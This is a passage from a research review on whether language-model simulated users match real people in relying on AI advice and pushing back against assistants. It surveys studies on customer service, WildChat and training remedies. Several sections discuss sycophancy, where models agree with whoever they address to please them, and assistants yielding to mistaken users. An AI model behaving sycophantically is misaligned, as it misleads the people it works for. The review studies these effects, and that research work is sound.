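The adviser's description affects revisions too. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, asked models yes/no questions about medical, scientific and legal texts, then told them that another assistant disagreed, without giving a reason. GPT-4o mini abandoned 10.0% of its right answers, and 16.9% when the other assistant was described as a specialist in the field. These figures correspond to $D$, the chance of giving up a right answer for wrong advice, for a model that has been given the evidence.

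The specialist label had a smaller effect in newer models. When both kinds of assistant gave identical arguments, the label raised the share of changed answers by 2.0 percentage points on average across four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Including an argument seems to matter more. In a separate test with five models, adding an argument to a specialist's disagreement raised the share by 13 to 36 points, although this estimate is imprecise because the prompts differed in length. Real assistants usually explain their answers, so a test that gives a simulated user only an answer could underestimate how easily the user changes its own.

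### Giving the model a role

In all of these advice experiments, the models answered as themselves. A model with no bias against algorithms might still portray a person who has one, since its training text describes many such people. Playing a role might also change what a simulated user says about trusting machines without changing which advice it takes.

Maier and colleagues provide some evidence that assigning a model a role can fail to override its own tendency. When they asked the chatbot directly how much to donate, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, whether they prompted it as a participant or as an adviser. People who received no advice gave £30 on average. In live conversations, however, the chatbot suggested donating £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. A simulated user's choices might likewise change over a conversation, so its answer to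 a single question is weak evidence of how it will behave. The donation decision also tested generosity rather than reliance on advice, and "participant" is a much less detailed role than most simulated users receive.

A more direct test would repeat Dietvorst's four conditions with a model playing a participant, then again with no role. It would check whether the share choosing the algorithm falls after seeing it err, as it did with people. The models in the 2026 rerun would suit this test well because they showed little bias when betting without a role. A large drop that appeared only with the role would therefore have to come from their portrayal of a person.

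## Do simulated users object to an assistant as people do?

In an ordinary conversation, nobody asks users whether they accept the assistant's advice, so users who doubt it have to say so. Their pushback gives the assistant a chance to correct itself. Simulated users resisted less than people did in customer service and sales. In general chatbot conversations, however, most of the recent models tested as simulated users pushed back more than people did, especially when the assistant was wrong.

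### Polite customers

The largest comparison covers customer service. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. Participants received a goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and chatted with an agent running on GPT-5.2. Thirty-one language models then played the same customers with the same agent.

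In one airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong booking, and the person playing the customer replied "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised and then told the agent to add three bags to a booking that the agent had just said was for a different route.

To measure how closely each model resembled people, Zhou and colleagues averaged six scores into an index from 0 to 100. Four of the scores compare how often people and simulated users did certain things, such as using polite words. If the two rates are $h$ and $m$, the score is

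$$\frac{2\min(m, h)}{m + h} \times 100$$

GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48. The other two scores compare how users rated the agent and how often the agent succeeded with them. The human scores come from comparing groups of participants with one another. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of any model.

| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
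|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 25.9 |
| How much information they gave, and when | 97.9 | 86.6 | 73.4 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 55.6 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 59.0 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 75.4 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 89.6 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 63.2 |

Differences in how they object explain little of the 17-point gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people. The model lost 42 points on style but only 6 on reactions to errors. The reactions score is also a poor measure of objections, because it counts emotional words, accusations such as "useless" and changes of plan in all of a user's messages, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. It may not count a calm objection such as "wrong reservation".

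Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users push back less than people when an interaction goes wrong. They report that simulated users made fewer accusations and often changed plan instead. GPT-4o changed plan in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. The paper's examples support the conclusion, but the researchers chose them to illustrate the pattern, so how much less simulated users object to actual errors is unknown.

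The participants were also playing a part, so someone told to return an air purifier couldn't decide to keep it. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) avoids this problem by using 2,790 conversations between a sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, where parents look for partners for their adult children. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment.

Chen took 374 of the conversations, stopped each at up to three points, and had Claude write the customer's next message from the customer's profile and the conversation so far. A language model sorted the real and simulated messages into five stages, from resisting to deciding to buy.

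| Customer's message | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Eventual non-buyers: resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Eventual non-buyers: considering | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Eventual buyers: resisting | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Eventual buyers: considering | 33.7% | 46.6% |

One real parent wrote "Busy", while the simulated parent at the same point asked "How much?" Real and simulated customers differed most after a sales pitch, when 45% of real messages and 75% of simulated ones showed the customer considering the purchase.

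The data do not establish Chen's claim that the simulator fails specifically on customers who will not buy. Chen bases this claim on the simulator being nearly accurate for customers who did buy. But the simulator had no information about who would buy later, and a refusal is often the reason a conversation ends without a sale. Suppose that at some point half of all customers say "busy" and leave, while the other half ask the price and buy. A perfect simulator would write each message half the time, so its messages would seem too keen compared with those of the customers who left and too reluctant compared with those of the buyers.

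Across buyers and non-buyers, simulated customers in the study resisted less often than real ones, in 14% of messages compared with about 20%. When Chen told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient, its average engagement came close to that of real customers. A difference between buyers and non-buyers remained, but even an accurate simulator would show one.

### Objections in ordinary conversations

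*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) uses WildChat, a large public collection of real chatbot conversations. Huang looked for replies in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. A simulated user received the conversation up to and including that reply and wrote the next message, which Huang compared with the real user's message. The main sample has 855 challenges and 922 endorsements.

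Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna, the main simulator, pushed back after 27.1% of both. Huang measures this failure of effect match with a stance gap:

$$G = (C_{\text{sim}} - E_{\text{sim}}) - (C_{\text{real}} - E_{\text{real}})$$

Here $C$ is the pushback rate after challenges and $E$ is the rate after endorsements. For Luna, $G$ is 0 minus 12.3, or about −12 percentage points (95% confidence interval −17 to −8). $G$ would be 0 for a simulator that objected too often by the same amount after challenges as after endorsements.

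The count may omit some of Luna's objections. After 21% of challenges, Luna said the assistant had misread its request, typically with a phrase such as "I meant". Real users did this after 6% of challenges. Claude read 40 of Luna's messages of this kind and found that about half reinterpreted the request, often by inventing something the user had never mentioned, while the other half restated the original position. Counting 30% to 50% of such messages as pushback shrinks the stance gap to between −8 and −5 points, and counting all of them removes it.

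Huang also tested four other simulators, the Claude models on only 200 conversations.

| | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users, main sample | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6 |

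GPT-6.1 Sol and the two larger Claude models responded to a challenge more like people do, but they objected far more often than people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 pushed back more than twice as often as real users after a challenge and more than three times as often after an endorsement. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 objected less than people did. The result for GPT-6.1 Sol is also unstable, because Huang ran it in two batches and only one showed it clearly responding to challenges more than Luna did.

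The most striking difference appeared when Huang split the replies by whether the assistant's position was correct, as rated by a language model.

| Assistant's reply | Pushback from real users | Pushback from GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Correct challenge | 19% | 21% |
| Wrong challenge | 24% | 49% |
| Endorsement of a correct claim | 7% | 16% |
| Endorsement of a mistaken claim | 12% | 58% |

People's objections depended mainly on whether the assistant agreed with them, while Luna's depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a user's mistaken claim, Luna often corrected the claim, even though it was playing the user who had made it. Claude read 20 conversations in which Luna disputed an endorsement. Luna corrected the user's own claim in ten of them, while none of the real users did.

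In one such conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, because crossing the edge takes forever while the hole evaporates in a finite time. The assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees the crossing. The real user replied by restating the argument. Luna objected that the argument fails because the infinite time is an artefact of the coordinate system.

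This matters for overreliance because the assistant often confirms a mistake the user has already made. In this report's earlier example of 100 questions, six of the eight wrong answers that the person accepted confirmed such a mistake. A simulated user like Luna would question many of these answers, giving the assistant a chance to correct them that most people would not give it. But users who push back don't always reject the answer, as Liu and colleagues' writing and planning study showed.

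### How far to trust the WildChat result

All of these pushback rates depend on the judgment of a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which labelled each message without being told whether a person had written it. Its labels agreed fairly well with Claude Opus 5.5's, and 88% of the real messages it labelled as pushback also carried human labels for negative feedback. But it found only about 45% of the disagreements in another public dataset. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged 100 conversations, Luna's stance gap disappeared. Huang collected no human labels using the study's own definition of pushback.

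The judgments of correctness are even less certain. The main judge belongs to the same model family as Luna, so if both hold the same false belief, Luna's mistaken objection would be counted as catching an error. As a check, Claude Opus 5.5 relabelled 150 challenges. With its labels, Luna pushed back after 25% of correct challenges and 50% of wrong ones, similar to the main results. Real users pushed back after 14% of correct challenges and 27% of wrong ones, so people may respond to correctness more than the main results suggest. Huang reports no such check for endorsements, where people and Luna differ most.

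The conversations were also not a random sample. Software selected the clearest challenges. In 50 challenges chosen at random, only 8% to 10% of real users pushed back. Huang found the endorsements by a different procedure, so they may differ from the challenges in topic or length. In the largest batch selected by a single procedure, Luna's stance gap was −8 points, with an interval that barely excludes zero.

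These weaknesses affect the stance gap more than the correctness split. The choice of conversations can't easily explain the 46-point difference after endorsements of mistaken claims, because real users and Luna responded to the same conversations. But Huang did not plan this analysis in advance, and it needs to be repeated with human judges.

### Does the simulated user know too much?

Huang suggests that Luna is subject to the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of ignoring what one knows when predicting how less informed people will behave. A person who believes a mistaken claim has no reason to object when the assistant agrees with it, but a model playing that person may object if it can identify the claim as mistaken.

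Other studies show that telling a model to play someone less knowledgeable does little to limit the knowledge it uses. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) compared six models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils on reading tests. They told the models to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old and added that such a pupil may not always be right. The benchmark pupils got 69% of answers right, while the models got 96% to 99%. Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the more capable models, scored highest and was therefore the least realistic. This agrees with *ChatBench*'s finding that simulated users make too few mistakes.

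The extra knowledge also shows in what simulated users ask. Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026), in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, had eight models write search queries for people who had not yet seen any results. One such person's friend is worried about mad cow disease after a trip to Britain. A real user might search for its symptoms in humans. A model's query instead included "prion disease" and "variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", terms the person would probably learn only from the results. Software flagged this kind of knowledge in 97 of 100 topics, although human checkers confirmed only about two thirds of the flagged terms.

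*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) compares a real user's complaint to a coding agent with a simulated user's. The real user said that a display was "just like not updating" and left the agent to find out why. The simulated user identified a programming mistake and told the agent which calls to fix. Across the study, this simulator's messages contained code about 3.5 times as often as real users' messages. If people report only symptoms, a test with such a simulator measures how well the agent works with another programmer rather than with them.

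One of Huang's results seems to count against the knowledge explanation. Luna disputed 54% of wrong challenges at first, and still disputed 52% when Huang told it to use only what the user had shown. If knowledge alone caused these disputes, limiting it should have reduced them more.

However, the instruction probably did not remove Luna's knowledge, just as the role of a schoolchild did not make the models read like one. The instruction also left Luna free to defend a claim the user had already made. Many of the wrong challenges were unwarranted refusals, which a person can recognise without expert knowledge. The curse of knowledge may therefore still contribute, but the result suggests that something else does too.

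Luna may well defend correct claims so often because simulated users are more persistent than real ones. A real user whose correct claim is challenged may decide that arguing isn't worth the effort. Real users changed the subject in 6% to 10% of their replies and were more likely to leave after a challenge than after an endorsement. The simulated users never changed the subject. Arguing takes a simulated user no effort, and Huang's prompt probably encouraged it to stay on topic. Persistence doesn't explain why Luna also argues against its own character's mistakes, and knowledge remains the better explanation for that.

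### Does it agree in order to please?

The simulated users in the customer-service and sales results resisted too little, which needs a different explanation. Many researchers point to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with or please whoever they are talking to. Companies train these models to be helpful, and the models may keep behaving that way when they play the user.

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for this habit in a model's internal activity. They had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on the same conversations from the user's side and from the assistant's, then subtracted its average activity in the assistant role from its average activity in the user role. The difference is a direction that runs from assistant to user. Traits such as "accommodating" and "cooperative" pointed in the opposite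 direction, toward the assistant.

The researchers then pushed the model toward the user role while it read real conversations and predicted when the user would leave. It predicted an early exit in 67% of conversations, up from 48%. This is good evidence that the assistant role contributes to compliance in this model. But the model predicted the right moment in at most 6% of conversations, so the change did not make it much better at predicting what people do.

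The same study shows why compliance and excess knowledge are hard to separate. In simulated maths tutoring, Qwen expressed doubt in 39% of its messages before any adjustment, compared with 34% for real students. But it misunderstood something in only 4% of its messages, compared with 22% for the students.

*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) reports that simulated students abandoned wrong answers at nearly the same high rate whether the teacher's feedback addressed their misconception, addressed a different one or was generic. The paper calls this sycophantic correction, but a model that already knows the right answer might also drop a wrong one at the first opportunity. To tell these explanations apart, a teacher would have to dispute a right answer. A sycophantic student would give in, while one that already knew the answer would not.

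Huang's wrong challenges come close to this test, and Luna disputed about half of them, so sycophancy toward the assistant can't be the main influence on Luna in these conversations. It is still a plausible cause of the customers' politeness. Chen rejects general sycophancy as an explanation because it would affect buyers and non-buyers equally. But an equal shift toward agreement would produce the pattern in Chen's data, given that the simulator also couldn't predict who would buy.

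### Can the task explain the conflict?

A model simulating a service customer often can't use its general knowledge to check the agent's claims, such as that a fare can't be refunded or that an order has shipped. Without an error it can detect, the model may default to cooperating. In WildChat, however, users state opinions and factual claims that the model can compare with its general knowledge.

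This fits only part of the evidence, because the customer GPT-4o played did have something to check. The agent had just described a booking for the wrong route, and the customer's instructions gave the right one. A simulated user may be good at noticing conflicts with general knowledge but bad at noticing conflicts with its character's own situation.

People who work with AI agents seem to object mostly to the second kind. *PersonaForge* (2026) found that real users pointed out errors in 38.7% of longer sessions. Of the five error categories it lists, losing track of the context was by far the most common, with about 7,000 corrections. Only 316 corrections concerned made-up information.

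A simulated user can sometimes judge when to make such corrections. In *TellOnce* (2026), a simulator of researchers who use coding agents stayed silent at 94% of the moments when the real researcher made no correction. It also recovered most of the real corrections, but identified the researcher's exact preference in only two thirds of them. These corrections concerned how the researchers wanted the work done, so general knowledge was not enough to predict them.

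The task can't be the whole explanation, because simulated users are also more agreeable than the real users in WildChat. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun et al., 2026) compared simulated users with about 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and a similar collection. The simulated users gave much more positive feedback. For GPT-5.2, about 27% of messages would need a different feedback label to match the mix of labels in real conversations.

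These findings are compatible with Huang's because a user can be too agreeable in most messages and too critical in a few. Luna did both. It acknowledged the assistant's reply 16% of the time after a challenge and 26% after an endorsement, compared with 2% and 6% for real users. Real users mostly neither thanked the assistant nor argued with it. Liu and colleagues looked at whole conversations, while Huang selected the moments when the assistant took a clear position, which is when a knowledgeable model has the most reason to object.

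Differences between models may matter as much as the task. The customer-service study used older models, and only one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, also appears in Huang's study. It objected slightly less than people did in WildChat, which is consistent with the compliant simulated customers in the customer-service study. The models that objected too often were all newer or larger. The choice of simulator also affects the agent's measured success rate, which varied by up to 9 percentage points in Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues' *Lost in Simulation* (2026).

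Some results may hold even with a poorly chosen simulator. In *FIGS* (2026), a test of whether assistants give in to users, DeepSeek's failure rate stayed between 38% and 42% whichever model played the user. But agreement between simulators doesn't show that any of them applies pressure as people do. If they all object mainly when the assistant is wrong, they rarely test whether it keeps a correct answer when a mistaken user objects.

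Running GPT-6 Luna on the τ-bench tasks would help separate the effect of the task from that of the model. Huang also proposes an experiment, with both real and simulated users, that randomly varies whether the assistant agrees with the user and whether it is right. Half of the assistant's errors could be about general facts and half about the user's own booking or instructions. If simulated users object too often to the first kind and too rarely to the second, both sets of findings could be right.

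## Can prompts or training on human data correct the mismatch?

Prompts have made simulated users more like people in some respects, but often less like people in others. Training on human data has worked better, but researchers have judged the trained simulated users mainly on final accuracy, writing style and the flow of conversation. Nobody yet knows whether training makes them accept wrong advice as often as people do.

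### Describing the person

The easiest remedy is to describe the user in the prompt, which needs no human data. Wang and Hu tried this with four of the models in their test of unchecked answers. They wrote eight descriptions that varied the user's familiarity with trivia, habit of checking answers and use of chat assistants.

The descriptions helped Phi-3.5 mini, which had accepted nearly every answer. Its level error fell from 37.8 to 20.0 points, and its reliance depended more on how certain the assistant sounded.

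| Answers used unchecked | Strong wording | Moderate wording | Weak wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 54% | 9% |
| Phi-3.5 mini, no description | 93% | 93% | 77% |
| Phi-3.5 mini, eight descriptions | 82% | 79% | 35% |

The descriptions improved level match and the match on wording effects, but worsened the match on subject effects. The drop from strong to weak wording grew from 16 points to 47, compared with 77 for people. However, the subject-effect error rose from 10.3 to 17.2 points. With weak wording, Phi now used 54% of the answers about religion but only 19% of those about philosophy, while people's rates for these two subjects were less than a point apart.

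Phi may have improved only because it initially relied too much on the advice. The same descriptions also lowered Qwen 7B's reliance, which was already far too low, so its level error rose from 42.6 to about 45 points. Mistral 7B barely changed, and Qwen 0.5B still looked up every answer.

Richer descriptions don't reliably help either. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) ran ten models through 12 classic psychology and economics experiments, such as bargaining games and choices between gambles. They tested each model under four conditions: with no role, with an instruction to act as a participant, with added demographic details, and with an added life story.

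To compare these prompts, the researchers estimated how likely the human and simulated data were to support the same conclusion about each of 45 hypotheses. Telling a model to act as a participant raised this score for 15 hypotheses and lowered it for 15. Adding demographic details raised the average score by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the life story barely changed the average, because it raised the score for some hypotheses and lowered it for others.

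Liu and colleagues also measured how well the sizes of the effects agreed:

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared difference between simulated and human effects}}{\text{mean squared difference expected if they were unrelated}}$$

The best combination of model and prompt scored 0.29, where 1 is a perfect match between simulated and human effects. Its squared errors were only about 29% smaller than if its effects had been unrelated to the human ones. Among simulated effects that pointed in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect. None of the 12 experiments involved advice from an AI, but a developer who wants to know how much a warning label reduces overreliance needs simulated effects that match human ones in size as well as direction.

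### Telling the model to know less

Another kind of prompt is meant to limit what the simulated user knows. Huang tried one with GPT-6 Luna, which had objected mainly when the assistant was wrong, whereas people objected mainly when the assistant disagreed with them. Huang instructed Luna to use only what the user had shown in the conversation and to react to whether the assistant agreed with the user.

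In a test on 360 conversations, this restored Luna's response to disagreement. Luna pushed back about 12 percentage points more often after a challenge than after an endorsement, close to the 10-point difference among real users.

The new instruction reduced Luna's fact-checking but left much of it in place. Before the instruction, Luna pushed back 41 percentage points more often when the assistant was wrong than when it was right. Afterward the difference was 31 points, so the instruction missed Huang's preset target of halving it. For real users in Huang's main sample, the difference was only about 5 points. Most of the improvement came when the assistant endorsed a mistaken claim. Luna's pushback in these cases fell from 57% to 41%, still far above the 12% for real users in the main sample.

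The instruction may have worked only because it named the cue Luna should react to. If so, this remedy is useful only for effects researchers have already measured in people. A developer who writes the expected effect into the prompt can't then use the simulated user to find out whether people show it.

### Showing the model what people did

Huang also showed Luna three real replies from similar conversations in which the assistant had taken the same stance, to see whether examples would work better than a description. Luna's pushback fell slightly, to about 24%, but remained almost equally common after challenges and endorsements. Three randomly chosen replies worked just as well. Huang concludes that examples teach the model how users talk, but not when they push back.

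Three examples are also too few to convey a rate. Real users pushed back after about 20% of challenges, so three randomly chosen replies to challenges would contain no pushback about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$).

Cherep and colleagues used more examples in the basket game, where players pay to reveal hidden numbers. Each model saw 12 games played by people, six with a hint and six without. This brought GPT-4o's checking closer to people's. In the default experiment, $K$, the largest gap between the human and simulated distributions, fell from above 0.7 to 0.34 or lower. It was also 0.34 or lower in the suggestion and discount experiments.

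The same remedy made Gemini 1.5 Pro's checking less like people's in two experiments. Its $K$ rose from 0.17 to at least 0.34 in the suggestion experiment, and from 0.16 to at least 0.36 in the discount experiment. The examples may have contributed, because Cherep and colleagues picked only games in which the person had revealed at least one number. A model that copied those games closely would always check before choosing, while some people choose without checking.

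The examples also left the models oversensitive to suggestions and defaults. So the examples improved level match in checking for some models but did not restore effect match.

Studies of longer conversations have found the same split between style and behaviour. *UXBench Pro* (2026) tested retrieval, which looks up relevant stored text and adds it to the prompt. Retrieval made simulated users' wording more realistic for 11 of 12 models but improved how they gave feedback to the assistant for only 3 of 10.

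*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) gave simulated players of the board game Othello 14 examples of human messages. When either these players or people asked for a solution, the assistant tended to supply a correct one. But the assistant supplied correct answers less often when people thought aloud and more often when simulated players did.

### Training on people's conversations

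Training changes the model itself, so it can draw on thousands of examples. The most relevant test is *ChatBench*, by Chang, Anderson and Hofman, because its participants used an assistant to answer questions with known correct answers.

The researchers used 396 multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and morality from MMLU, a widely used test of language models. In the main study, 650 people each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and earned 10 cents for each right answer. The main study and two pilots produced 7,336 conversations in total.

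About half of the participants answered each question alone before opening the chat. The assistant helped them more often than it hurt them. They corrected 54% of their wrong first answers and replaced 10% of their right ones with wrong ones.

That 10% is a share of all the questions that people first got right, including those on which the assistant was also right, so it differs from $D$, the chance of abandoning a right answer for wrong advice. If the assistant was wrong on a fifth of those questions, and people switched to wrong answers only on that fifth, they would have abandoned half of their right answers when the advice was wrong.

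Chang and colleagues built a simulated user by giving GPT-4o a question and asking it to write the user's first message to the assistant. After each reply, GPT-4o either wrote another message or submitted an answer. Before training, this simulated user consistently got far more questions right than people did.

The researchers then turned the real conversations into training examples. Suppose a person sent two messages and then chose option B, which was wrong. This conversation gives three examples:

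1. The model sees the question and learns to write the person's first message.
2. The model sees the question, the first message and the assistant's reply, and learns to write the second message.
3. The model sees the whole conversation and learns to submit "Answer: B".

A conversation with $k$ user messages gives $k+1$ examples. The last is the most relevant to reliance because it trains the model to submit the answer the person chose, whether or not it was correct.

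Chang and colleagues trained the simulated user on conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the other 159. For each test question and assistant, they generated ten new conversations and compared the simulated user's accuracy with real people's.

| | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama | Average error, GPT-4o | Average error, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant answering alone | 0.49 | 0.61 | 20 points | 20 points |
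| Untrained simulated user | 0.41 | 0.39 | 19 points | 23 points |
| Trained simulated user | 0.63 | 0.65 | 15 points | 17 points |

Training improved level match for accuracy, reducing the average error by 4 to 6 points. It also raised the correlation, so the simulated user and people were more likely to find the same questions hard. This is a limited kind of effect match, because it doesn't show how the simulated user would respond to a warning label or a reward.

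The gains look smaller when compared with the first row, where the assistant was asked each question directly, without a simulated user. These results correlated more strongly with human accuracy than those from the untrained simulated user. The trained simulated user's correlation was higher than this simple method's by 0.14 for GPT-4o but only 0.04 for Llama.

### The right accuracy with the wrong reliance

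A simulated user can match people's accuracy without accepting wrong advice as often as they do. Suppose the questions have two options and the assistant is right with probability $q$. If the user follows right advice at rate $A$ and wrong advice at rate $O$, then

$$\text{accuracy} = qA + (1-q)(1-O)$$

With an assistant that is right 80% of the time, these three users are equally accurate:

| | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Accuracy |
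|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 90% | 40% | 84% |
| Cautious simulated user | 80% | 0% | 84% |
| Trusting simulated user | 100% | 80% | 84% |

The cautious one never accepts wrong advice but loses just as many points by rejecting good advice. Real people showed a similar pattern in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where an AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Participants in some versions of the experiment followed the advice more often and so made more correct decisions, but they were no better at telling right advice from wrong.

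Conversation adds another way to reach the same accuracy, because users can go wrong before they receive any advice. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which people answered incorrectly even though GPT-4o, asked directly, always got the question right. GPT-4o gave the right answer in 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43% and a wrong answer in 21%. When it didn't give the right answer, this was often because the person had left out information or asked a slightly different question. A simulated user could therefore learn to make as many mistakes as people do by asking vaguer questions, without changing how it treats wrong advice.

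Training may still have brought the simulator's reliance closer to people's, since the final examples include people who accepted wrong answers. Researchers could check this with the ChatBench data by taking the test conversations in which the assistant's last answer was wrong and comparing how often the trained model and the real person submitted that answer. This would give $O$ for both. Measuring $D$ would require a first answer from the simulated user, which the ChatBench simulator never gives.

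### Training on larger collections of behaviour

Ordinary chat logs provide far more training data than experiments do. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model, UserLM-8b, on 343,951 WildChat conversations. GPT-4o first summarised what each user wanted. UserLM-8b then learned to write the user's messages from that summary and the conversation so far, and to end the conversation where the user had.

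In one test, the user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, stayed in its role only 39% of the time. Otherwise it usually gave an answer, which a person who needed help wouldn't have. UserLM-8b stayed in its role 94% of the time.

In another test, the assistant couldn't answer and suggested a different topic. UserLM-8b kept to its original question 95% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o.

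Both results suggest that training makes the model behave less like an assistant. But Naous and colleagues give no human rates for these tests, so UserLM-8b could be more stubborn than people. Refusing to change the subject is also different from rejecting a wrong answer.

GPT-4o also did worse as the assistant on maths and coding tasks when UserLM-8b played the user, scoring 57.4%, compared with 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user. Naous and colleagues call the lower score more realistic, but they didn't have people do the same tasks. Some of the drop may be because UserLM-8b often added requirements that were not part of the task, such as a ban on certain programming functions.

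*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* provides stronger evidence that such training is useful. It used simulated users to train assistants, then had 283 people compare the results. An assistant trained with a simulated user that had learned from WildChat beat the original assistant in 58% of comparisons. An assistant trained with an ordinary role-playing model won 51%, no better than chance.

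In a separate benchmark, the advantage was largest for open-ended tasks such as creative writing and was not significant in maths or coding, where wrong answers are easiest to identify. The study measured preferences rather than reliance, so it can't show whether simulated users match people's level of overreliance or the effects on it.

These simulated users may work better partly because they have less assistant behavior to unlearn. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that language models predict users' messages more accurately before companies train them to follow instructions, and argues that this training makes them less likely to produce resistant or off-topic messages. UserLM-8b also did better when its training started from a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant.

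### Training on psychology experiments

Chat logs rarely record whether a user believed an answer, but experiments record every choice. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They gave the model a written version of each person's session and trained it to predict only the person's responses.

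Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than Llama did. On average (geometric mean), it gave a probability of 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 56% for Llama. It also beat specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments compared. When Centaur played three of the games, its behaviour varied in much the same way as people's did. This is promising for simulating reliance on AI advice, where averages can hide very different strategies.

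Centaur's predictions were much weaker for logical reasoning, which its developers deliberately left out of the training data. In an experiment with questions based on the LSAT, Centaur gave people's actual answers a typical probability of only 19%, compared with 15% for Llama. If the questions had the LSAT's usual five options, giving each option an equal probability would have yielded 20%.

Critics mostly dispute that Centaur is a model of the human mind. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, argue that matching people's choices doesn't show that the model chooses as they do. They gave other language models information about one of the learning tasks, without training them on it, and some fit people's choices about as well as Centaur. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that Centaur does the same thing in every experiment,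 continuing a story about someone else's choices. It accepts that Centaur may keep getting better at predicting those choices.

Most of this criticism matters little to a developer who needs a simulated user, because a good prediction is useful even if the model reaches it in an inhuman way. It matters more when the developer wants to use Centaur in a new situation. If Centaur has learned patterns from past experiments and not the reasons for people's choices, its success in those experiments is weak evidence of how it would respond to an assistant's advice. Binz and colleagues describe tests in several new situations, including moral decisions and economic games, but none with advice from an AI.

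### Larger models

Switching to a larger model helps much less than training. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) compared 12 models on 30 tests of people's attitudes and behavior around online security. The best and worst models' scores differed by only 13 points, and smaller models often did better than larger ones. This may be because more capable models are worse at imitating people's shortcuts and mistakes.

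Increasing model size helped trained simulated users more than it helped models prompted to play users. The larger UserLM beat the smaller one on all six of Naous and colleagues' measures, while GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini on only two. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators*, assistants trained with role-playing models gained little when those models grew from 14 to 32 billion parameters. When the trained simulated user grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters, the win rate of the assistant trained with it against the original assistant rose from 68% to 75%.

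Training can also outweigh a large difference in model size. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) had models write descriptions of users for a simulator to act on. Replacing a 4-billion-parameter model with a 122-billion-parameter one raised the simulator's score from 3.41 to 3.53, while training the smaller model raised it to 4.95. In *MIMESIS* (2026), a trained 9-billion-parameter model scored 94.0 for realistic behaviour over a conversation, compared with 80.6 for Claude Opus 5. Most of that advantage came from how the trained model exchanged and paced information, which is a different skill from judging advice.

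### Training on acceptance itself

Researchers have trained small statistical models directly on people's decisions to accept or reject AI advice, but these models can't hold a conversation. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) estimates $p(a \mid x)$, the probability that a person accepts a recommendation that contradicts their own decision in a case with features $x$. In a loan decision, the features might include the applicant's income and debts. If $p$ is 0.3, the person switches to the AI's recommendation 30% of the time.

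Two later models include more of the situation. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) first fits a model of how people decide alone, then of how an AI's recommendation shifts each person's decisions. It covers advice shown immediately, advice shown after the person's first answer, and explanations shown without a recommendation. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) trains a small neural network to predict a person's decision from the case, the AI's prediction and its explanation.

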